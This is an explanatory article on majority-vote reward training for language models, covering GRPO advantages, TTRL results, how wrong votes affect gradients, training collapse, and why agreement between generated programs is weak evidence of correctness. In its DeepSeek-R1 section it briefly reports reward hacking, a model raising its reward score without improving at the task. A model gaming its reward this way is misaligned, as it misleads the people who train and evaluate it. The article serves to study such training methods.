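# Majority-vote reward training for code generation

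## How majority-vote reward training works

Majority-vote reward training is a label-free method for improving a language model, meaning that nobody supplies a correct answer, a reference solution or a trusted test for the training problems. The model attempts each problem many times, and a short script finds the most common final answer. Attempts that reached that answer earn a reward of 1, and the others earn 0. Reinforcement learning then makes attempts like the rewarded ones more likely.

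The method has produced large gains on competition mathematics, where each answer is a single number and votes are easy to count. Counting votes is harder when the answers are programs. Most experiments in both mathematics and code generation use contest problems and open models of about 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, which are small by current standards, so the results may not carry over to larger models or everyday software work.

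### Samples and verifiable rewards

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. A temperature setting controls how strongly the draw favours likely tokens. Always choosing the most likely token is called greedy decoding. Because the draws are random, eight runs on the same question can produce eight different chains of reasoning and several different final answers. Each run's output is called a sample.

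Reinforcement learning trains a model on samples. A reward function scores each sample, and the algorithm changes the model's parameters to make high-scoring samples more probable. The older method for training chatbots took its scores from a reward model, a second network that learns to predict which response people would prefer. *Tulu 3* (2024) replaced the reward model with a verification function and named the resulting method "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards". A verifiable reward comes from a check against something outside the model, such as an answer key.

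DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, used such checks as rewards for mathematics and contest programming. For mathematics, the company required the final answer in a fixed format, such as inside a box, so that a simple rule could compare it with the known answer. For contest programming, it ran each program against a predefined set of tests. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, trained on rule-based rewards alone, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME 2024, an American school mathematics contest whose answers are whole numbers. The company did not use neural reward models for reasoning tasks because in large training runs it had seen reward hacking, in which a model's score goes up without the model getting better at the task.

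### From rewards to updates: GRPO

A reward needs something to compare it with. If a model already solves a problem nine times out of ten, one more correct sample is weak evidence that anything should change. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the long-standing algorithm, gets its point of comparison from another network, typically about as large as the model itself, that predicts the expected reward. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which first appeared in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), drops that network. It draws a group of samples for the same question and compares each one with the rest of the group:

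Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here rᵢ is the reward of sample i, mean(r) and std(r) are the average and standard deviation of the rewards in its group, and Aᵢ is the sample's advantage. A positive advantage raises the probability of the sample's tokens and a negative one lowers it. The more unusual the reward is within the group, the larger the advantage's effect. With a single reward at the end, every token in a sample has the same advantage, so a flawed step in a high-reward solution is reinforced along with the rest. GRPO also limits how much one update can change the probabilities and penalizes drift from a reference copy of the model. *DeepSeekMath*'s experiments used groups of 64 samples, and DeepSeek-AI later used 16.

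When all the rewards in a group are equal, every numerator in the formula is zero and the group gives no update. The denominator is also zero, so a small constant added to it prevents division by zero (*OR Else*, 2026). *SeRL* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) discards questions on which the samples agree almost completely or hardly at all, citing the zero advantage of all-correct and all-incorrect groups. Nearly unanimous groups, by contrast, have a small standard deviation, so dividing by it inflates their advantages, a bias that Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out.

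### From voting to training

Majority voting was used to choose answers before it was used as a reward. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) proposed a method that requires no training. Self-consistency samples many chains of reasoning for one question, extracts the number after "The answer is" from each, and returns the most common one. The hypothesis was that correct chains of reasoning, even when they differ, tend to reach the same answer more often than incorrect ones do. With 40 samples per question, the method raised the accuracy of Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, from 56.5% with greedy decoding to 74.4%.

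That requires 40 runs for every question. Huang, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*, moved the repeated sampling into training. They sampled 32 chains of reasoning per training question, kept the ones that reached the most common answer, and fine-tuned a 540-billion-parameter PaLM model to reproduce them, without using the true answers. On GSM8K, accuracy under voting rose from 74.4% to 82.1%. They also found that the most common answer was more likely to be right when a larger share of the samples agreed on it.

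Test-Time Reinforcement Learning (TTRL), which its authors released in April 2025, puts the vote inside the reinforcement learning loop. The name refers to training on the questions the model will face at test time, without their answers. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, run the following steps for each question:

1. Sample 64 responses from the current model, at a temperature of 0.6 for most models and 1.0 for the Qwen2.5-Math models and those with long reasoning training.
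2. Extract the final answer from each response.
3. Count the answers and take the most common as the pseudo-label, the answer that training will treat as correct.
4. Keep 32 of the 64 responses for training. Give a reward of 1 to each one whose answer matches the pseudo-label, and 0 to the others.
5. Compute the advantages and update the model with GRPO.

The vote uses all 64 responses, but the update uses only half of them to save computation. Training makes 80 passes over the small AIME set and 10 over the larger MATH-500. Each pass takes a new vote with the updated model, so the pseudo-labels can change during training. Huang and colleagues instead fine-tuned on votes already taken from the original model.

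Majority-vote reward training differs little from training with verifiable rewards. In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain that a verifiable reward is 1 when the extracted answer equals the true answer, while the majority-vote reward is 1 when it equals the most common answer among the samples. They also show that a larger sample makes the vote more stable, but if the model's most probable answer is wrong, more sampling makes that answer more likely to win.

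### A worked example

Suppose the question is 17 + 28 + 46, and eight samples give the answers below. The correct total is 91. Carrying 1 instead of 2 from the units column gives 81, and forgetting to carry gives 71.

| Sample | Extracted answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91 | 1 | +1 |
| 2 | 81 | 0 | −1 |
| 3 | 91 | 1 | +1 |
| 4 | 91 | 1 | +1 |
| 5 | 71 | 0 | −1 |
| 6 | 91 | 1 | +1 |
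| 7 | 81 | 0 | −1 |
| 8 | 92 | 0 | −1 |

The answer 91 has four votes, 81 has two, and 71 and 92 have one each. Four out of eight is not a majority in the strict sense, but the rule only asks for the most common answer. The rewards average 0.5 and their standard deviation is also 0.5, so each matching sample has an advantage of (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = +1 and each of the others has −1. (Some software divides by seven instead of eight when it computes the standard deviation, which would give ±0.94.)

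Later in training, perhaps seven of the eight samples reach 91. The average reward is then 0.875 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so each matching sample has an advantage of only +0.38, while the other sample has an advantage of −2.65. Once all eight samples match, their advantages are zero and the question no longer contributes to training.

The procedure never checked the addition. If 81 had won the vote, the samples with 81 would have had a positive advantage and the correct ones a negative advantage. The samples with 71 and 92 would still have scored 0, which is part of why wrong votes can train a model well. On problems that the model never solves, an answer key gives every sample 0 and the model doesn't change, whereas a vote always has a winner, so the model moves towards some wrong answer.

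### What TTRL achieved

Zuo and colleagues trained each model on the questions of one benchmark and then measured its accuracy on the same questions. The table shows the accuracy figures from the June 2025 version of their paper, averaged over 16 sampled responses per question. MATH-500 is a set of 500 competition problems, and GPQA-Diamond is a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond |
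|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7 → 15.8 | 32.7 → 73.0 | 24.9 → 26.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.9 → 23.3 | 60.5 → 80.5 | 31.8 → 33.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B (non-thinking mode) | 26.9 → 46.7 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

In the best-known result, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open mathematics model from Alibaba, rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024. The same model lost 1.4 points on GPQA-Diamond, where no model in the table gained more than 4.9. The smallest model started at 24.9% on that benchmark, about what guessing among four options would give.

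Zuo and colleagues' NeurIPS 2025 poster gives different figures for the AIME result, 16.7% before training and 43.3% after. These come from greedy decoding, with one answer per question. AIME 2024 has only thirty problems, so the model solved five before training and thirteen after. The gain is about 27 points with either way of measuring. The project's code repository, PRIME-RL's *TTRL* (2025), lists three repeat runs of an early version of the code, two at 43.3% and one at 46.7%, a difference of one problem.

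To check whether training on test questions without their answers had only adapted the model to those questions, Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one benchmark and tested it on the others, where it also improved. They also ran ordinary reinforcement learning on MATH-500 with the true answers, which should come close to the best possible result on that set, and the majority-vote run followed nearly the same curve. On AMC, another contest set, the average response of the trained 1.5-billion-parameter model beat the original model's 16-sample vote by more than 20 points, so training did more than make a single response as good as the original vote.

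Fang and colleagues tested the same reward with separate training questions. They started from 500 problems without answers and had the model write new ones, settling tied votes in favour of the shortest answer. After three rounds, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's score on MATH-500 had risen from 47.6% to 52.6%, compared with 49.7% after one round of training on 7,500 problems with true answers. The gain is much smaller than TTRL's, but Fang and colleagues used a different model, already tuned to follow instructions, and did not train it on the test questions.

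### Grading programs by running them

Majority voting is easy to use in mathematics because the grader already compares two short strings. Code graders no longer compare strings. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, which introduced OpenAI's Codex model, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) argued that matching a program's text against a reference solution cannot account for the huge number of other programs that do the same job. They found that wrong programs often resembled the reference more closely than correct ones did.

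The grader runs the program on a set of tests, each of which pairs an input with the output a correct program should give. The usual reward is 1 if the program gives the expected output on every test and 0 otherwise, so a program that passes sixteen tests out of seventeen scores 0. *Entropy-Regularized Rank-Masked Policy Optimization for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning in Code Generation* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) writes this reward as a formula. The reward is only as good as the tests. If none of them includes an empty list, a program that crashes on empty lists can still score 1.

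Contest problems usually come with public tests, which appear in the problem statement as examples, and hidden tests, which the organisers keep for grading. A program that fails a public test is wrong, but Xu and colleagues note that a program that passes all of them may still fail a hidden one.

The standard measure of success is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled programs is correct. With k = 1 it is plain single-sample accuracy, pass@1. Drawing exactly k programs and looking for a success gives a noisy estimate, so Chen and colleagues draw a larger number n (200 in their experiments), count the c programs that pass, and compute for each problem

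pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the chance that a random choice of k programs contains no correct one. With ten samples of which two are correct, pass@1 is 0.20 and pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or about 0.78. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems in the authors' own test set with one sample each and 70.2% with a hundred. Both numbers matter for label-free training, since a method can raise pass@1 by making the samples more alike and lose some of the rarer correct solutions that pass@k would have caught.

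Many of the experiments on code report these measures on LiveCodeBench, which Jain, Han and colleagues (2024) built from problems on the contest sites LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces. Each problem carries its release date, so researchers can limit a test to problems newer than the model's training data. By May 2024 the collection held 511 problems, with about 17 tests each. LeetCode does not make its hidden tests directly available, so Jain, Han and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo write programs that generate inputs for the LeetCode problems. They also left out problems that accept several correct answers, which helps any method based on agreement because all correct programs for the remaining problems must give the same output for a valid input.

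The benchmark has since grown to more than 1,000 problems, according to the evaluation company Vals AI, and the strongest models have little room left to improve on it. Claude Fable 5.1 led the leaderboard on Vals AI's *LiveCodeBench* (2026) page with 90.52% on 1 September 2026, and the company no longer runs new models on the benchmark. It is still hard for small open models. Xu and colleagues measured a pass@1 of 26.0% for Qwen3-4B and 25.6% for Qwen3-8B before further training.

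### Voting on programs

Suppose a model writes eight correct programs to add up the even numbers in a list. One uses a loop, another a single built-in call, and the rest differ in variable names, comments or spacing. If the vote compares their text, each program counts as a different answer and gets one vote. The reward function that Zuo and colleagues published would break this tie by picking the program that came first. That program would have an advantage of +2.65, and the other seven would each have −0.38. Counting every tied program as a winner would not help either, because eight equal rewards give no update.

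In 2022, Wang, Wei and colleagues restricted self-consistency to questions with a fixed set of possible answers and suggested that open-ended text would need a good measure of whether two outputs agree. Later researchers faced the same problem with programs. The method in *Noisy Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for Code LLMs* (2026) avoids voting on raw text because programs with the same structure can differ in names, comments and formatting. In *Majority Voting for Code Generation*, Launer, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) also conclude that consistency between programs must be judged by something other than matching text.

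A majority vote on programs requires a rule for when two programs count as the same answer. One option is to strip out the names and comments and compare the remaining code. Another is to run the programs on the same inputs and compare their outputs. These rules can give different results, since a loop and a built-in call can produce the same outputs with different structures. Comparing outputs can also miss differences, because two programs that agree on ten inputs may differ on the eleventh.

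## Why voting works for single-value answers, and when it stops

A wrong pseudo-label does less damage than one might expect, because the model learns from the rewards, and many of these are right even when the label is wrong. Zuo and colleagues therefore measure both label accuracy, which is how often the pseudo-label is the true answer, and reward accuracy, which is how often a sample gets the reward it would have got if scored against the true answer.

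If the true answer wins the vote, every reward is right. If a wrong answer wins, the samples fall into three groups:

- A share m gives the winning wrong answer. These samples get 1 and should get 0.
- A share c gives the correct answer. These samples get 0 and should get 1.
- The rest give other wrong answers. These samples get 0, as they should.

Reward accuracy on that question is therefore 1 − m − c. The correct answer lost the vote, so c can't be larger than m. The table shows two ways 64 samples might divide after a wrong vote.

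| Errors | Winning wrong answer | Correct answer | Other wrong answers | Reward accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered | 8 | 4 | 52 | 81% |
| Concentrated | 40 | 12 | 12 | 19% |

The label is wrong in both rows, but 80% of the rewards are correct in the first row and only 20% in the second. Over a training set with label accuracy L, reward accuracy is L + (1 − L)(1 − m − c), where m and c are averages over the questions with a wrong vote.

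### Lucky hits on AIME

Zuo and colleagues use the term "lucky hit" for a wrong sample that correctly gets 0 because it differs from the pseudo-label, even though the pseudo-label is also wrong. When they began training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on AIME 2024, label accuracy was 37%, but reward accuracy was 92%. The model's errors were so scattered that its most common answer made up 16.6% of its predictions. During training, label accuracy rarely rose above 50%, while reward accuracy stayed above 75%.

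These figures fit the formula. With L at 0.37 and reward accuracy at 0.92, m + c must average about 0.13 on questions where the vote was wrong. The other 87% of the samples on those questions were lucky hits.

High reward accuracy is easy to reach on hard questions, though. The untrained model was right in about 13% of its attempts, so a rule that gave every sample 0 would have a reward accuracy of about 87% and teach the model nothing. Reward accuracy also counts every sample equally, even though some carry more weight in training. The advantages in a group sum to zero, so the samples that match the pseudo-label carry as much total weight as all the others together. After a wrong vote, every matching sample is wrong.

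### Questions with four options

The same arithmetic may help explain why TTRL gained so little on GPQA-Diamond. An AIME answer can be any whole number from 0 to 999, so wrong answers can scatter widely, but a GPQA question has only four options. If a wrong option wins the vote, only two other wrong options remain, and neither can have more votes than the winner. Reward accuracy on that question is then at most two-thirds, and reaches that only if the three wrong options tie and no sample is correct. If the samples spread evenly over all four options, reward accuracy is one-half.

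This is an inference, since Zuo and colleagues did not report reward accuracy for GPQA-Diamond. The model may instead lack the scientific knowledge that the questions require, which voting can't supply. Another of their experiments shows that gains can shrink even when the number of possible answers isn't limited. They divided MATH-500 into five levels of difficulty and trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on each one separately. Accuracy rose by 45.4 points on the easiest level, from 25.9% to 71.2%, but by only 16.8 points on the hardest. They attribute the difference to the model's limited prior knowledge of the harder material.

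### How wrong labels cancel across problems

Lucky hits explain why a wrong vote does limited harm, but they don't explain how a model learns answers that the vote got wrong. On AIME 2024, 37% of the labels were correct, or about eleven out of thirty, yet the trained model solved thirteen problems.

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, look for the explanation in how training combines the problems in a batch. For each problem, training computes a gradient, the direction to move the model's parameters to make high-reward samples more likely. It then adds up the gradients for the whole batch and uses the total to update the parameters. With 64 to 128 problems in a batch, a problem's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. In one batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority vote was wrong on 76 of the problems that the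 model sometimes solved. Wilson and colleagues estimate that the update still raised the chance of a correct answer on 82% of those problems, because the gradients from the rest of the batch outweighed the effect of the wrong label.

Whether a batch moves the model in the right direction therefore depends on how the errors add up. Wilson and colleagues split the majority-vote update into two parts:

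G_vote = (1 − s) G_true + E

G_true is the update that true labels would give on the same samples. The shrinkage, s, is the fraction of that update that is lost under voting. The misdirection, E, is the component of the voted update perpendicular to G_true. Shrinkage acts much like a lower learning rate, whereas misdirection changes the direction of the update.

Suppose a fraction ε of the B problems in a batch have wrong labels. The length R of the misdirection, relative to the length of G_true, is given by

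R² = ε (e²/g²) × [1 + (εB − 1)ρₑ] / [1 + (B − 1)ρ_g]

Here e and g are the typical lengths of one problem's sideways error and its true-label gradient. The number ρₑ measures how much the errors of different problems point the same way, and ρ_g measures the same for their true-label gradients. If the errors point in unrelated directions, ρₑ is zero and the sum of the errors grows only with the square root of the batch size, like the distance covered in a random walk. The true-label gradients share a common direction, so their sum eventually grows in proportion to the batch size.

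For example, suppose half the labels are wrong, e = g, and ρ_g = 0.02. If the errors are unrelated, R is 0.29 for a batch of 256 problems and 0.15 for 1,024. If the errors are as well aligned as the true gradients, R is 0.54 for 256 problems and never falls below 0.5, however large the batch.

In mathematics, the measured errors were nearly unrelated to one another. For Qwen3-4B-Base before training, the alignment between true-label gradients averaged 0.022 on problems where the vote was correct and 0.0066 on problems where it was wrong. The alignment between majority-vote errors averaged 0.0004 and 0.0002 respectively, about what a random reward would give.

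### Comparing the two updates

Wilson and colleagues then measured the angle between the majority-vote update and the true-label update. The cosine of the angle is 1 when two updates point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. Even two true-label updates from different problems are far from parallel, with cosines between 0.37 and 0.84, because most of each gradient is specific to its problem. After a correction for this sampling noise, the cosine between majority-vote and true-label updates was 1 within error on all five models. The models came from the Qwen and Llama families and had between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters. (The corrected figure is an estimate and can come out slightly above 1.)

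The comparison leaves out problems on which all sixteen samples were right or all were wrong, because true labels give no update there. For Qwen3-4B-Base, this excluded 92 of 256 problems. Including them raised the misdirection from 43% to 75% of the length of the true-label update, but the corrected cosine was still 0.985, with 1 inside the margin of error.

To separate the effect of the number of errors from that of their pattern, Wilson and colleagues flipped some of the true rewards for Qwen3-1.7B-Base. They chose the flips at random in one version, and in the other they took rewards away from the longest correct responses and gave them to the shortest incorrect ones. The table shows the corrected cosine with the true-label update.

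| Intended share of rewards flipped | Random flips | Flips by the length rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.003 | 0.773 |
| 20% | 1.011 | 0.287 |
| 30% | 1.036 | −0.129 |

Random flips left the update's direction unchanged because they affect every reward in the same way on average. If each reward r flips with probability ε, its expected value becomes (1 − 2ε)r + ε. Subtracting the group's average removes the constant ε and leaves the original update multiplied by 1 − 2ε. With 20% of the rewards flipped, the expected update is 60% as long and points the same way. The length rule's errors accumulate because they push the model towards short answers on every problem. With 30% of the rewards flipped by this rule, the update pointed slightly away from the true one.

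Errors can therefore be concentrated in two separate ways. Many samples can contain the same mistake on one problem, which raises m and lowers reward accuracy there. Or the model can make the same kind of mistake on many problems, which changes the direction of the whole update. A wrong answer that wins 60% of the votes on one problem may do little harm to the batch if the errors on other problems are unrelated. Wilson and colleagues expect self-generated labels to fail where errors recur across problems, as with widespread misconceptions. All their measurements are on mathematics, and programs often share errors.

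### True labels still end ahead

Updates from majority-vote rewards and from true labels can agree at each step and still lead to different models. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base twice on the same mathematics problems, once with each kind of reward, using 256 problems per step and 16 samples per problem. They then drew 64 samples for each MATH-500 problem. After 20 steps, single-sample accuracy had risen by 23.7 points with majority-vote rewards and 26.2 points with true labels. But the accuracy of the 64-sample vote had risen from 74.7% to only 77.2% with majority-vote rewards, compared with 84.5% with true labels.

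Doubling the batch to 512 problems did not close the gap, so misdirection within single updates is unlikely to be the cause. Errors that build up across updates may explain part of the gap. Over nine training steps, the average cosine between the errors of different steps was 0.030, far below the 0.400 for true-label updates but well above the 0.001 for a random reward. The errors also accumulated slightly faster than a random walk.

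Some of the learning carried over to new problems. Among 134 of the hardest MATH-500 problems, none deliberately used in training, the original model's vote was wrong on 66. The majority-vote run corrected 13 of these but also turned three correct votes into wrong ones. The labels had to come from the current model, though. At step 20, the original model's votes were nearly as accurate as the current model's, but they produced only 63% of the true-label update, compared with 98% for the current model's votes.

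These training runs were short and used a single model. Wilson and colleagues also note that Qwen models improve even with rewards unrelated to correctness, so a gain on a Qwen model is weak evidence that it learned anything from the labels.

### Sharpening and collapse

Longer training runs work less well. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) argues that majority-vote rewards make the answers that were initially most likely even more likely, whether or not they are right.

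Their analysis follows one question. Let p be the probability that the model gives the majority answer, and let β be the strength of the penalty for drifting away from the current model. If training fully optimised the reward before the next vote, the new probability would be

p′ = p e^(1/β) / (p e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

The odds of the majority answer grow by the same factor with each step. With β = 1, an answer that starts at 40% goes to 64%, then 83%, then 93%. A real update covers only part of each step, but He and colleagues prove that p still converges to 1 if the same answer keeps winning and every update makes reasonable progress. They checked this on four MATH-500 problems, training on each separately with 1,024 samples per vote. The winning answers went from 7% to 15% of the samples at the start to 98.5% to 99.8% after 50 steps, and the winner never changed.

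The theorem considers one question at a time, but a real batch contains many. He et al. found that sharpening on one set of problems can help with others. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with majority-vote rewards on 32 problems for which the same wrong answer had appeared in more than 40% of 64 samples. After 100 steps, label accuracy on these problems was zero, yet the model had improved on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023. This fits the finding that a problem's own label has little effect on its outcome, but Qwen models can also make similar gains from unrelated rewards.

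He et al. trained the same model on a larger set of about 17,000 mathematics problems, with eight samples per problem. At first, majority-vote rewards matched or beat true labels on three contest benchmarks. Then accuracy fell while the reward kept rising, because the model's samples increasingly agreed on wrong answers. The researchers adjusted the temperature, the batch settings, the drift penalty and the number of samples, but even with the most stable combination, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes over the data.

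The collapse came sooner in some settings. The model collapsed within 180 steps with 32 samples per problem and within 220 with 16, while runs with eight or fewer lasted the full pass. More samples make the vote more reliable, but they also push the model harder towards the winning answer. Making many small updates from one batch of samples was worse still, because the rewards were soon based on an outdated model's answers, and in the most extreme setting the model collapsed within 20 steps. Rewards based on the model's confidence also led to collapse, as they do on code.

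The size of the training set also affected stability. In 600-step runs, training stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems and collapsed with 512 or more. He and colleagues suggest that a small set lets the model memorise answers to particular problems without changing its general behaviour. After 600 steps, the model trained on 512 problems had moved about twice as far from its starting point as the one trained on 32. The stability of small sets may explain why TTRL worked well on the small AIME 2024 set, even over many passes.

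How soon a model collapses also depends on the starting model. He and colleagues define collapse as the step at which reward accuracy drops below 1%. By the 1 − m − c rule, that requires a wrong vote on nearly every problem and almost no samples with an answer that is neither the majority's nor the correct one. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed by step 40 and Qwen2.5-1.5B by about step 200, while DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a model with long reasoning training, kept its reward accuracy above 80% throughout. Across seven models, those that took longer to collapse also gained more from ordinary training with true labels. The collapse step could therefore serve as a low-compute, label-free test of which models are worth training.

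### Early lock-in

On any one question, training may settle on an answer long before the model is nearly certain of it. *The Race Is Decided Early!* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2026) studies how training with majority-vote rewards settles on one of two answers with similar probabilities. Each step draws a small group of samples, often only eight, so the second most likely answer sometimes wins the vote by chance. Winning raises that answer's probability, which makes it more likely to win again. Once either answer has a clear lead, the reward widens it.

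They derive a formula for the chance of an upset. Let d be the initial difference between the logits of the two leading answers (the scores that the model converts into probabilities), η the effective size of a training step, and σ the accumulated noise from the votes. For small steps, the runner-up wins with probability

P(Z > d / (σ√η))

where Z is a random number from the standard normal distribution. If the two answers start level, the runner-up wins half the time. If the leader starts one unit of σ√η ahead, the runner-up wins about 16% of the time, and with two units about 2%. Larger steps make upsets more likely because each noisy vote counts for more.

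This version assumes that each answer's logit moves independently. In a real network the answers depend on the same parameters, so an update that lowers the probability of a third answer can also lower that of a leader. The simple formula fitted the results only when Hwang and colleagues multiplied the step size by 12 to 40. They therefore measured these side effects before training and used them to simulate each run. The simulations were better at predicting whether the initial leader would win than a statistical model they had fitted to the actual outcomes.

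Hwang and colleagues tested two Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Each model was tested on 500 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark with ten options per question. A question counted as decided once one option reached a probability of 95%. In the question sets that they kept training on for 300 steps, 1,792 questions were decided, and the model's answer did not later change on any of them.

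An early upset can help as well as harm, because the leading answer is sometimes wrong and the runner-up right, as happened on 113 of the 500 questions for the smaller Qwen model. Training on many questions at once also made upsets more common. The initial leader won 68% of the time in sets of 64 questions, compared with 83% without shared training. He and colleagues assume that the same answer keeps winning, but this is less safe for close questions and small groups of samples than for their test with 1,024 samples. Hwang and colleagues studied only single-letter answers given without prior reasoning, so their formula may not apply to long solutions or programs.

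### Falling reward accuracy as samples grow alike

Lucky hits depend on wrong answers being scattered, and training for agreement removes that scatter. Pan, Yan and colleagues (2026) call this the consensus trap in *CoVerRL*. When they ran TTRL on the MATH training problems with Qwen3-1.7B-Base, label accuracy stayed at around 70%, but reward accuracy fell from nearly 95% to about 80%.

If label accuracy stayed at 70%, the formula from the start of this section implies that m + c on the questions with a wrong vote rose from about 0.17 to about 0.67. This means that the share of samples on those questions that got the wrong reward rose from about one in six to about two in three.

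Skipping questions on which few samples agree can remove some wrong labels, but not errors that the samples agree on. Pan and colleagues tried dropping questions where the winning answer had less than 10% or 20% of the samples. Label accuracy improved at first, but the advantage faded as the model's answers grew more alike, and reward accuracy did not improve at all.

In Pan and colleagues' own method, CoVerRL, the model that writes the solutions also checks them. After each vote, the model reviews up to eight of the solutions that reached the winning answer, and training skips the question unless the model judges more than half of them correct. The model learns to check from the votes themselves, treating solutions that reached the winning answer as correct and a solution with the least common answer as incorrect. It is important to train on equal numbers of the two kinds of check. When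 Pan and colleagues combined majority voting with an existing method that trains a model to check and revise its work but lacks this balance, the model learned to reject almost everything.

With CoVerRL, reward accuracy stayed above 90% and label accuracy rose from 75% to 88%. Across three models and four benchmarks, the average accuracy of first attempts was 2.7 to 3.8 points higher than with TTRL. The advantage grew to between 4.7 and 5.9 points when the models could check and revise their answers.

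In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Wu, Tan and colleagues choose the pseudo-label without a vote. They observe that the correct answer to a complex problem is often in the minority. Their method takes one solution for each distinct answer, summarises it, and has the model choose the most plausible. Qwen3-8B rose from 29.1% to 55.8% on AIME 2024, 9.1 points more than with standard TTRL.

In both methods, the model that made the errors also has to recognise them. In CoVerRL's training run with Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the share of incorrect solutions the model rejected rose from about 22% to nearly 50%, so it still accepted about half.

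## Why agreement between programs is weak evidence that they are correct

Researchers can take a majority vote on programs by running them and comparing their outputs. The result gives some information about correctness, but how much depends on which inputs they run, how often wrong programs make the same mistake, and whether the task has only one correct output. Majority-vote rewards are usually considered unsuitable for code. *Learning on the Job* (Hübotter, Diaz-Bone and colleagues, 2025) restricts the method to structured outputs such as numbers and multiple-choice letters. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (Wang and Heckel, 2026) lists code among the method's limitations because agreement between samples does not reliably indicate correctness.

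### No general test for equivalence

Two programs are equivalent if they give the same output for every possible input. Ideally, a vote would count equivalent programs as one answer, however different their text. But no algorithm can decide for every pair of programs whether they are equivalent. This follows from a theorem that Henry Rice published in 1953. If a property depends only on what a program computes, and some programs have it and others don't, then no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has that property.

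No checker can always decide whether two programs are equivalent. To see why, suppose one could. For any program P and any input x, we can write a new program that ignores its own input, runs P on x, and then prints 0. This new program is equivalent to one that only prints 0 exactly when P eventually stops on x. The checker could therefore decide whether any program stops on any input, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

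The theorem rules out a method for deciding whether any two programs are equivalent, but many particular pairs are easy to decide. Contest problems also limit the size of the input, so in principle one could run both programs on every allowed input, but in practice there are far too many. A task that takes a list of 100 numbers, each between 1 and a billion, has 10⁹⁰⁰ possible inputs. Researchers instead run the programs on a few chosen inputs and treat agreement as evidence of equivalence. Even true equivalence would only mean that the programs are all correct or all wrong.

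### The consensus score

The consensus score of Xu and colleagues measures this kind of agreement. For each problem, the model reads the problem statement and writes ten probe inputs, one at a time, with instructions to make each one structurally different from those before it. Xu and colleagues add the example inputs from the problem statement and run 16 sampled programs on the whole set. With K inputs, the score of program i is

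sᵢ = (1/K) Σⱼ 1[zᵢⱼ ∈ Mⱼ]

Here zᵢⱼ is the output of program i on input j, and Mⱼ is the set of most common outputs on that input. The term 1[…] equals 1 if the program's output is in that set and 0 otherwise. A program whose output is among the most common on nine of twelve inputs therefore scores 0.75. The formula doesn't compare any output with a known correct one.

A program that crashes or runs out of time on an input gets no credit for it and has no vote. When several outputs tie for first place, every program that gave one of them gets credit. A high score usually means that many programs agreed, but these rules allow exceptions. If all 16 programs give different outputs, each output has one vote, so they all tie and every program gets full credit. If 15 programs crash, the sixteenth gets full credit for any output.

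Xu and colleagues give one example in which the score works perfectly. The task is to count the arrays that keep the same differences between neighbouring elements as a given array, while each element stays within its own bounds. The first element and the differences determine the rest, so the answer is the number of possible first elements. On one probe input, the possible first elements were 1 and 2, so the correct output was 2. The 16 programs gave four different outputs:

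| Output | Programs | Result on hidden tests |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | All pass |
| 3 | 4 | All fail |
| 0 | 3 | All fail |
| 1 | 2 | All fail |

On the ten generated probes, all seven correct programs scored 1.0 and all nine wrong programs scored lower. The correct programs were in the minority, and their outputs won the vote only because the wrong programs disagreed with each other. If all nine wrong programs had given the same wrong output, that output would have won by nine votes to seven.

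### Inputs that miss the difference

In Xu and colleagues' other example, each program must add up 1 + N + N² + … + Nᴹ and print "inf" if the total is more than a billion. All 16 programs agreed on all ten generated probes, so they all scored 1.0. The probes included N = 2 with M = 20, where the total is 2,097,151, and N = 2 with M = 30, where the correct output is "inf". But two of the programs failed a hidden test with N = 2 and M = 29, where the total is 1,073,741,823, just over the limit. They printed the total instead of "inf".

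A program that compared only the last term with the limit would behave this way. With N = 2, the last term is about 537 million at M = 29 and about 1.07 billion at M = 30, so the mistake shows only at M = 29. With N = 3, it never shows. Probes can easily miss an error this narrow, even if they include inputs on both sides of the limit.

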